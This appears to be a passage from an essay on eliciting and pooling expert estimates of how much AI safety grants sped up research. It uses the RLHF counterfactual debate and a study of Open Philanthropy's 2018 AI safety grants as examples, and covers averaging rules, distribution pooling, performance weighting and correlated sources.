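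The same reasoning limits the benefit. Christiano wanted RLHF early so researchers could start on harder problems, such as having AI systems debate each other to help people judge their answers. He concedes that most of this follow-up work did not go well with GPT-3 and only later began to succeed, and he calls this the most compelling argument against the impact of his work. Researchers could have studied methods that suited smaller models while waiting for somebody else to build RLHF. If so, those two or four years of research brought less safety than they seem to have.

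Christiano thought a lasting difference in outlook lay beneath these particular points. He tends to explain technology by fundamentals, while Habryka sees more chance and contingency, and Christiano finds Habryka's explanations implausible for other technologies too. No fact about RLHF will settle that difference, but because it affects many cases, it can be tested on a reference class. Someone could ask each of them how many of 20 earlier machine-learning techniques had an independent version within two years, then look up the answers. Whoever's estimate was less accurate would have a reason to change their view on RLHF as well.

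### Six researchers and nine grants

Christiano and Habryka chose their questions as they went along. Nuño Sempere ran a more orderly comparison in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022). He recruited six researchers whose judgement he trusted and who knew something about AI safety to judge the same nine grants. These were all the grants of more than $10,000 that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had made in 2018 to reduce risks from AI. They included $429,770 to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI and $1,145,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for safety research.

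Sempere asked how valuable each grant had been compared with the others, counting only what would not have happened without it. He asked about the grant rather than the project because some projects could have found money elsewhere. Participants answered with ranges, such as "1 to 10 times as valuable", that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value.

They did this in several stages:

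1. They compared pairs of grants in an app, which worked out a value for each grant from the comparisons.
2. They sorted the grants into groups, compared each grant with one reference grant in its group, and compared the reference grants with a larger unit, one year of Paul Christiano's work.
3. They looked at both sets of results and gave a best guess.
4. About a month after the first estimates, they discussed the grants for an hour and then gave new estimates, by dividing roughly 100 points among them.

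The most striking result is that, in many cases, the ranges one participant gave for the same grant in the first two stages did not overlap. Somebody might say 10 to 100 by one method and 500 to 1,000 by the other. A difference between two people can therefore be partly noise. Christiano and Habryka, who each gave a quick guess in a comment, differed by a factor of five, which is small enough that noise could explain much of it. A funder can measure this noise by asking each respondent the same question in two forms before looking for deeper reasons why two respondents differ.

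Many participants gave most of the value to a single grant. One assigned 71% of the total to the Oxford grant, 3.3 times as much as to the runner-up. Several grants seemed close to worthless to most of the group, and participants disagreed about how much harm a grant could have done.

After the discussion, Sempere found the estimates "mostly in agreement". For one grant, the six ranges were:

| Low end | High end |
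|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 48 | 90 |
| −16 | 54 |
| 41 | 124 |
| 23 | 233 |
| 20 | 180 |

(The fifth is an 80% range.) All six ranges include the values from 48 to 54, so the group agreed in that sense. But a range from 0.1 to 1,000 overlaps with almost anything, and one person thought the grant might have done harm while another was nearly sure it was worth at least 48. Overlapping ranges show that nobody has ruled out everybody else's view, but people with overlapping ranges may still make different decisions.

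It is hard to tell how much the discussion changed anyone's opinion. Participants accidentally gave averages before it and medians after it, and when someone's range is very wide, the two can differ greatly even if their opinion hasn't changed. One of the six only read the notes of the discussion, and another had not given a best guess beforehand. Sempere had also sent everybody a briefing that contained some of his own opinions, which may have made the estimates more similar from the start.

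He regards the agreement as a weak sign of accuracy. The participants may have learned facts from each other, deferred to whoever knew most about a grant, or given in to social pressure. He suggests that a separate group could make its own estimates, to see whether they are similar. That would test whether the result depends on who took part, though, as with reciprocal scoring, both groups could share a mistake.

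Sempere came to prefer estimates that set out each step, because other people can then challenge them. In one of his own, he multiplied a 12% chance that AGI arrives before 2030, a 30% chance that it is then built in Britain, a 90% chance that DeepMind builds it, and the 5-point increase, from 50% to 55%, that the Oxford group makes to the chance that it goes well. He concluded that the group reduces existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers, by 0.081 percentage points. The product is 0.16 points, so he seems to have multiplied by the 50% starting chance as well. When he replaced the numbers with ranges he got 0.52 points, but multiplying the averages of those ranges gives about 0.06, so he may have misplaced a decimal point. Readers can find both problems in a few minutes because he showed his steps, which they couldn't do if he had given only a bare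 "71%".

The experiment asked about value, not delay. Since V = b × D, one participant may rate a grant highly because nobody else would have done the work for years, and another because the work was extremely useful even though it came only a month early. Their ratings would match even though their estimates of the delay differed widely. Participants can also agree about the delay but give different ratings because they disagree about how much good the work does.

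A funder could repeat the exercise for delay with little work, since the original took 20 to 40 hours in total. Participants would estimate b and D separately, all using the same antecedent and outcome, and would report medians before and after the discussion. If the estimates of b converged but those of D did not, the group should spend its next hour on who else could have done the work and how soon.

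## Combining estimates that differ widely

A funder who asks several people about the same grant may get answers that range from weeks to years but need a single figure or distribution. Combining the answers, which statisticians call pooling, makes sense only if everyone answered the same question, so the funder should check that first.

For the invented evaluation test, three people could correctly answer 4, 12 and 48 months if one imagined losing the grant, another the team and the third all philanthropic funding. Their average, 21 months, wouldn't answer any of the three questions. The same goes for estimates of different outcomes, such as publication and adoption. (In the RLHF dispute, Christiano's "few days" and Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks can't be averaged, because the two men had imagined away different things.)

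To check whether respondents imagined the same scenario, the funder can ask each of them who would have published the result instead. Somebody who names the same team with another philanthropy's money has imagined the loss of one grant, while somebody who names staff at an AI company has probably imagined losing much more. If the answers don't match, the funder should ask for the estimates again with clearer wording, or report them separately by scenario.

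### Five answers and three averages

In another invented case, a $250,000 grant paid for a safety method. Five people estimate how much later anyone would have published an equivalent method without that one grant. Three employees of an AI company answer 1, 3 and 6 months, the grantmaker answers 24, and the grantee answers 60.

The funder could take the arithmetic mean, the median, or the geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five answers multiplied together. The table also shows what happens if one person changes their answer.

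| Rule | The five answers | If the grantee says 120 months instead of 60 | If the first employee says one day instead of one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 18.8 months | 30.8 months | 18.6 months |
| Median | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Geometric mean | 7.6 months | 8.8 months | 3.9 months |

The arithmetic mean is the right choice if each respondent is equally likely to be correct and every extra month of delay is worth the same. It gives the average delay to use as D in V = b × D. Its weakness is that the longest answer dominates. The grantee's answer contributes 12 of the 18.8 months, and the grantee also has the most to gain from a large figure.

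The geometric mean suits cases where a person is as likely to double the true delay as to halve it, which is often a reasonable assumption when answers range from weeks to years. But it gives very short answers too much influence. When the first employee changes "a month" to "a day", the pooled delay falls by nearly four months, although the answer itself changed by only about four weeks. A single answer of zero would make the pooled delay zero, and a negative answer can make it meaningless.

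One exaggerated answer can't move the median much, which is useful when some respondents would benefit from reporting a long or short delay. But this is a drawback if the person with the extreme answer is the only one who has seen the relevant documents. The median is also unstable when few answers lie near the middle. If the employee who said one month hadn't answered, the median would have been 15 months instead of 6.

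### When somebody answers "never"

A second member of the funded team then joins the panel and says that nobody would ever have published the method. The arithmetic and geometric means can no longer be calculated, because no finite number can represent "never". The median rises from 6 months to 15, halfway between the third and fourth answers.

Replacing "never" with a large number doesn't solve the problem, because the combined estimate then depends on which number the funder picks. If the funder writes down ten years, the arithmetic mean of the six answers is 36 months and the geometric mean is 12 months. If it writes down a hundred years, the means are 216 and 18 months.

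The model questionnaire avoids this by asking for the chance of "never" separately. The funder can average these chances. If the first five people each put the chance at 5% and the sixth puts it at 90%, the pooled chance is 19%. The funder then pools the dates people gave assuming the method would have arrived, and should weight each person's dates by the chance that person gave of the method arriving at all. The sixth person gave arrival only a 10% chance, so their dates would count for about 2% of the total instead of a sixth.

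### Averaging the benefit instead of the delay

For funding decisions, the length of the delay often matters less than how much good the earlier arrival did. Suppose companies switch to a new kind of model 12 months after the method's publication, and the method doesn't work on it. The earlier arrival then brings at most 12 months of benefit, however long the delay would have been.

The funder should apply this cap to each answer before averaging. The five delays of 1, 3, 6, 24 and 60 months become benefits of 1, 3, 6, 12 and 12 months, which average 6.8 months. The sixth respondent's "never" also becomes 12 months, so it can be included, and it raises the average to 7.7 months. The grantee's answer counts as 12 months whether it is 60 months or 600.

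The average delay is 18.8 months, so applying the cap after averaging gives 12 months, which is far too high. The grantmaker's answer includes 12 months that bring no benefit, and the grantee's includes 48. Spread over five people, those 60 months raise the average delay from 6.8 to 18.8 months, offsetting the short delays that the employees reported. But if the employees are right, the grant gained only a few months, however long the grantee thinks the wait would have been.

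When there is a deadline, averaging the estimates first can instead understate the grant's value. Suppose the grant matters only if the method would otherwise have missed a deadline 20 months after its publication. Two of the five answers imply that it would have missed the deadline, but the average delay of 18.8 months implies that it would have met it.

In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk on how to question experts, Morgan warns, as a general rule, against ever combining experts' distributions before feeding them into a non-linear model, one in which doubling the input doesn't double the output. The cap is such a model. For a single uncertain quantity, the warning is stricter than necessary, because averaging the experts' full probability distributions and then applying the cap gives the same expected benefit as applying the cap to each expert's distribution and then averaging.

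Averaging estimates before calculating a grant's value can mislead more when two quantities are uncertain. Suppose one respondent thinks a method is worth $100,000 a month and came one month early, while another thinks it is worth $10,000 a month and came ten months early. Both value the grant at $100,000. A funder who averages the monthly benefits and the delays separately gets $55,000 × 5.5, or about $300,000, which is three times what either respondent believes. The funder should calculate the grant's value for each respondent and then average the results.

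### Combining whole distributions

If respondents give an early, a middle and a late date, the funder can fit a curve to each person's dates and combine the curves. There are two standard rules. The linear pool averages the probabilities that people give to each possible delay:

p(D) = w₁p₁(D) + w₂p₂(D) + … + wₙpₙ(D).

The logarithmic pool multiplies them, after raising each to the power of that person's weight, and rescales the result so that the total is 100%:

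p(D) ∝ p₁(D)^w₁ × p₂(D)^w₂ × … × pₙ(D)^wₙ.

Averaging and multiplying both use weights that add up to one. According to *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026), averaging usually preserves each person's influence and often leaves several peaks, while multiplying usually produces a more concentrated distribution that is closer to having a single peak.

The difference is greatest when there are two camps. In the table, one camp has a median of 3 months and the other 48. Both are fairly confident, giving early and late dates at half and double their median. The curves are normal distributions on a logarithmic scale. In the last row, the funder takes a shortcut and averages the two early dates, the two medians and the two late dates.

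| | Early (10%) | Median | Late (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-delay camp | 1.5 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| Long-delay camp | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| Linear pool | 1.9 months | 12 months | 76 months |
| Logarithmic pool | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Averaging the dates | 13 months | 26 months | 51 months |

Each camp gives only a 10% chance to a delay between 6 and 24 months. The linear pool also gives it 10%, but the logarithmic pool gives it 80%, so a funder who used the logarithmic pool would be confident of an answer that nobody on the panel believes. The linear pool's median has a similar flaw, because 12 months falls in the gap between the camps, so the funder should show the two peaks as well as the median.

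The logarithmic pool is better when people have different pieces of evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a monster under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and the other under the second, and each almost rules out the bed they checked. The linear pool gives the third bed only a 50% chance, whereas the logarithmic pool gives it about 95%. Similarly, one respondent might know that a university group had dropped the problem and another that a company had cancelled its project. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* also reports that the logarithmic pool typically does better on real data. But it works badly if somebody is wrongly certain, because if one respondent gives "never" a chance of zero, the pooled chance is zero too, whatever the others think.

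The choice between a linear and a logarithmic pool depends on why people disagree. If the camps dispute a single fact, such as whether a company's own version was nearly finished, one of them is probably right and the linear pool represents the situation better. If they know different facts, it is best to share those facts and ask again, and to use the logarithmic pool only when that isn't possible.

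The linear pool tends to be too wide when every expert is well calibrated, meaning that their 80% ranges contain the true answer 80% of the time. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) proves this, but adds that the ordinary linear pool can be useful when experts are overconfident. They usually are. Morgan collected 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions, in which people's ranges were consistently too narrow. (To limit this, he asks for the extremes first and the best estimate last. The model questionnaire would probably be better in that order too.)

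Each rule is also inconsistent in its own way, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains. With the linear pool, the result depends on whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling. Suppose one person gives a 20% chance of a replacement within a year and another gives 80%. Then a rival's draft turns up, and such a draft is four times as likely to exist if a replacement was close as if it wasn't. If both people update first, they reach 50% and 94%, which average 72%. If the funder pools first, it starts from 50% and reaches 80%. The logarithmic pool gives 80% in either order.

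With the logarithmic pool, the result depends on how the funder divides up the answers. Suppose two people both give a 50% chance to a delay of under 24 months, but one thinks it would probably be under 6 months and the other thinks it would probably be between 6 and 24:

| | Under 6 months | 6 to 24 months | Over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Second person | 10% | 40% | 50% |
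| Logarithmic pool | 22% | 22% | 56% |

The pooled chance of a delay under 24 months is now 44%, although both people said 50%. No formula avoids both problems. Some statisticians argue that the pooled distribution isn't any one person's belief and needn't behave like one. That is fair, but a funder should still fix its categories before it sees the answers, so that nobody can choose categories that give a convenient result.

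Averaging the dates is the simplest method. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* describes it as a reasonable option but notes mixed evidence on how well it performs. It is risky when people disagree as much as they do about delay. In the two-camp example, the averaged range of 13 to 51 months excludes everything that the short-delay camp considers likely. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, compared the methods on 33 panels that had answered some questions with known answers. Averaging people's dates or values failed a standard statistical test of fit to the known answers on 18 of them. The equal-weight linear pool scored much better, and its worst score was only just below the test's threshold.

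### Weights from seed questions

The methods so far give everyone equal weight. Roger Cooke's "classical model", which he and his colleagues introduced in 1988, gives more weight to people who do well on seed questions. These are questions whose answers the organiser already knows or will soon learn. Experts answer them in the same form as the real questions, usually with a median and a 90% range.

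The method scores each expert on statistical accuracy and information. Statistical accuracy measures how well the expert's stated probabilities fit the true values. An expert who gives 90% ranges for ten quantities should expect about one true value to fall outside its range. Three misses could still be bad luck, since a perfectly calibrated expert would have at least that many 7% of the time. The figure is 1% for four misses and 0.2% for five. The information score measures how narrow the ranges are, so that nobody can do well by always answering "between a day and a century". An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their accuracy is below a cut-off. Accuracy varies much more between experts than information does, so an expert who is usually wrong can't get a high weight by giving very narrow ranges.

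In one panel that Colson and Cooke describe, Rothlisberger and colleagues asked nine experts what fishing and other uses of the Great Lakes would have been worth if the St Lawrence Seaway had never opened, so that ships had not brought in invasive species. The seed questions were about fish catches, spending and costs in 2006, figures that appeared in official reports only after the interviews. Only two of the nine experts received any weight, 65% and 35%. Their combined accuracy score on the seed questions was 0.93 out of 1, compared with 0.04 when all nine counted equally. The two weightings still gave similar median answers to the real questions, and the main difference was that the equal-weight ranges were 34% wider on average.

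*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) covers 49 panels with 516 experts. Eight of these panels assessed the effectiveness of grants for children's health with four to seven experts each, so the method can work with a group as small as the one that knows an alignment grant. Cooke and colleagues calculated performance weights from some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights on 42 of the 49 panels.

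Their advantage came from being more informative. Their average accuracy on the held-back questions was slightly lower than that of equal weights (0.43 compared with 0.54). A funder who mainly fears false confidence might reasonably prefer equal weights.

Cooke and colleagues also measured errors in the central estimates. Taking the median of a performance-weighted linear pool reduced the error by 58% compared with averaging the experts' medians. An equal-weight linear pool reduced it by 29%. The equal-weight pool needs no seed questions, so half of the improvement was available to anyone who asked for ranges and combined the distributions.

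There are several objections to performance weights:

- Cooke invented the method, and much of the evidence for it comes from him and his co-authors. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, reach a milder verdict. They say that performance weights usually produce better-calibrated and more informative results, but that equal weights often do quite well against more complicated methods.
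- The weights can be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights from different sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it swung all the way between zero and one.
- Good answers to seed questions may not mean good answers to the real ones. None of Colson and Cooke's 33 panels has any data on the quantities that people actually wanted to know. For counterfactual delay there never will be any.

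The last objection is the most serious for alignment, and it makes the choice of seed questions very important. Colson and Cooke warn against general-knowledge questions, on which experts do no better than anyone else. The best source would be a funder's unpublished records of proposals it refused. The funder could describe ten of the problems those proposals addressed and ask how many months passed before somebody published a solution to each. Until a funder has such records, it should weight all the estimates equally.

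Estimates shouldn't get more weight because they come from famous people. Hanea and colleagues report that weights based on citations, or on how experts rate themselves or each other, do not reliably identify good judges of uncertainty. The head of a lab's safety team may know far more about alignment than a junior engineer and still give a range for the delay that is much too narrow.

### Discussing the estimates

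Discussion, unlike weighting, can change the answers. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates and reasons, see what the others said, and revise over several rounds, usually aiming for consensus. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") has two rounds of estimates. Participants investigate the question and answer privately, discuss their differences as a group, and then answer privately again. The organiser combines the second answers mathematically, so the group doesn't need to reach consensus.

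Keeping estimates private prevents people from following the most senior person in the room. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues*, a study of AI, national security and human performance, used a version of IDEA with 33 participants. Both rounds of scores were anonymous, and the group sought agreement only on what technical terms meant. For an alignment grant, the funder should probably run the discussion anonymously and in writing, because a grantee is unlikely to openly contradict a grantmaker who will decide on the next grant.

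Discussion is especially good at exposing misunderstandings. In the panel of five, the employees might explain that their company's own version was nearly finished, and the grantee might ask whether the company had ever meant to publish it. If it hadn't, the employees were estimating when their company would have had the method, while the grantee was estimating when the world would have. That difference, which the initial check missed, could explain most of the gap between 3 and 60 months.

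Hanea and colleagues report that people in IDEA exercises tend to stay close to their first answers and change them only when they hear a good reason. In experiments, discussion sometimes improved individual judgements and usually improved the group's. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* says that the protocol has helped groups predict which research findings would replicate. This task is closer to judging alignment work than most uses of the protocol, but its predictions can eventually be checked against a replication, while nobody can observe what would have happened without a grant. Both works were written by people who helped develop IDEA.

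A common objection to discussion is that it produces agreement without accuracy. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, which used Cooke's method to study surgery, criticises committees and Delphi for trying to remove uncertainty by making people agree. But people's estimates can move closer together while their ranges widen, as *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts* found in a study of risks to New Zealand's bays. The funder can check for forced agreement by keeping the estimates from both rounds. If the medians converge and the ranges shrink, but nobody can name a fact they learned, the group has probably just conformed.

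Discussion also makes the answers depend on each other, and Hanea and colleagues found little evidence on whether its benefits outweigh that drawback. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found empirical support lacking for almost all the available methods. For a single grant, the smaller workload is therefore a good reason to choose the IDEA approach, which takes two short rounds with five people and needs no seed questions.

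### Correcting for each role

A funder with answers about many projects can estimate how far each role's answers typically differ from the others'. A simple model treats every answer as the true delay multiplied by a factor for the respondent's role and by some random error. In logarithms, the factors become sums:

log(answer) = log(true delay) + shift for the role + error.

If grantees answer 6, 12 and 24 months for three projects and lab staff answer 2, 4 and 8 months for the same three, the grantees' answers are three times as long. The model can use this ratio to put both groups' answers on the same scale, even if nobody knows which group is right. Without that adjustment, a project rated only by its grantee would look three times as good as it should relative to a project rated only by lab staff.

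The funder can't tell from the answers alone where the true delay lies on that scale. Grantees might exaggerate threefold, lab staff might understate threefold, or both might be wrong. The funder also needs some measured delays, such as those of refused applicants. If these show that grantees report twice the true delay, lab staff must be reporting two-thirds of it.

In the panel of five, this correction changes the employees' estimates from 1, 3 and 6 months to 1.5, 4.5 and 9, and the grantee's from 60 to 30. If the grantmaker's 24 needs no correction, the median rises from 6 months to 9 and the average capped benefit from 6.8 to 7.8. The longest estimate is still 20 times the shortest, so the usual bias of each role does not explain most of the disagreement in this example.

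Estimating the shifts properly would take dozens of projects, and Colson and Cooke note that statistical models of this general type are difficult to use in practice. One shift per role may also be too crude, because pride can shorten a grantee's answer about the grant but lengthen their answer about the team. The funder would therefore need a separate shift for each antecedent. Even a correction that is right on average is unfair to a grantee who answered carefully. With only a few projects, the funder should report the typical gap between roles without adjusting individual answers.

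### Ten colleagues with one story

The methods described so far can go badly wrong if the respondents share a source. For example, ten employees might hear a manager say at a meeting that their company would have had the alignment method two months later, and all repeat that estimate to the funder. Their ten answers would contain roughly as much evidence as the manager's remark.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, all n people are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The error of their average is then the same as for

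n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With ten people and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8 people. Asking ten more colleagues raises it only to 1.9, and no number of them could raise it above 2. INSEAD Knowledge suggests that ten similar experts may be worth two or three independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation between about 0.25 and 0.45. If all ten are repeating one remark, the correlation is close to 1 and they count as a single person.

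Ten matching answers also look more certain than they are, because people often take a narrow spread as a sign that the answer is well established. Some pooling rules make this worse. Suppose each of the ten gives a median of 2 months and an 80% range of 1 to 4 months. The linear and logarithmic pools both leave that range unchanged. But if the funder multiplies the ten distributions together without scaling the weights to sum to one, each answer is treated as new evidence, and the range shrinks to 1.6 to 2.5 months.

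The questionnaire should include a question about each respondent's sources of information, to identify any they share. People who rely on the same meeting, document or colleague go into one group, and each group counts as one estimate. If the three employees in the panel of five all relied on one presentation about their company's plans, they form one group, with a median of 3 months. The three groups' estimates are then 3, 24 and 60 months, so the overall median rises from 6 months to 24, and the average capped benefit rises from 6.8 months to 9.1. Here, grouping respondents by source changes the combined estimate far more than choosing between the median and the geometric mean did.

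Deciding which estimates to group together requires judgement. Three employees who heard the same presentation may each have checked it against their own work, and if so, they deserve more weight together than one person. If the funder has seed questions, it can check how often two people err on the same side of the true answer. If not, it should calculate the result with and without the grouping and report both.

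Adding someone with a different source of information is more useful than adding another person from the same office. The funder could ask a rival group, or someone who has left the company. The funder can also include the replacement rate from past cases as an extra estimate, since its errors have different causes. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* (Winkler and Clemen, 2004), a study of a different kind of judgement, found that adding experts and adding methods can both improve accuracy, with diminishing returns.

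### What to report

Morgan thinks it is generally better to show the range of experts' judgements than to combine them, because when experts have very different theories, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's view. That is good advice for the published record, but a funder comparing 40 grants will need a summary of each. The funder can publish these summaries too, as long as the individual answers always appear with them.

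The report should list each person's role, their dates, the chance they gave that the result would never have arrived, what they were asked to imagine was absent, and where their information came from. If the respondents discussed their answers, the report should include the answers from before and after the discussion. Names are usually unnecessary. If there is only one grantee, however, the role will identify that person, and the funder should tell them so before asking.

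Suppose each answer from the panel of five is the median of a distribution with a constant replacement rate. The equal-weight linear pool then has a median of about 6 months and an 80% range from about two weeks to more than six and a half years. The expected benefit under the 12-month cap is 6.7 months, almost the same as the 6.8 months from the single figures. The report should name the pooling rule and the weights, and include a graph if the pooled distribution has more than one peak.

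The main reason for the spread in this case is disagreement about whether the company's own version was really close to publication. A sentence saying so helps a reader more than another decimal place in the average, because it identifies something that somebody could check.

**Whether the decision changes.** *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a study of river restoration, suggests that when experts differ greatly, it may be best to run the analysis separately with each one's judgements and see how the result changes. A funder deciding whether to pay $250,000 for a similar project could do this for different values of the method:

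| Value of the method per month | Benefit needed to cover the cost | Respondents whose answers justify the grant |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 0.8 months | All five |
| $50,000 | 5 months | Three: one employee, the grantmaker and the grantee |
| $20,000 | 12.5 months | None, because the cap is 12 months |

If each month gained is worth $300,000 or $20,000, the panel's disagreement doesn't affect the funder's decision. At $50,000 a month, the pooled benefit of 6.8 months is worth $340,000, which favours the grant, but the employees' answers alone average 3.3 months, or about $167,000, which does not favour it. Before relying on the pooled average, the funder should ask the company for a dated record of how far its own version had got, and whether it had planned to publish.
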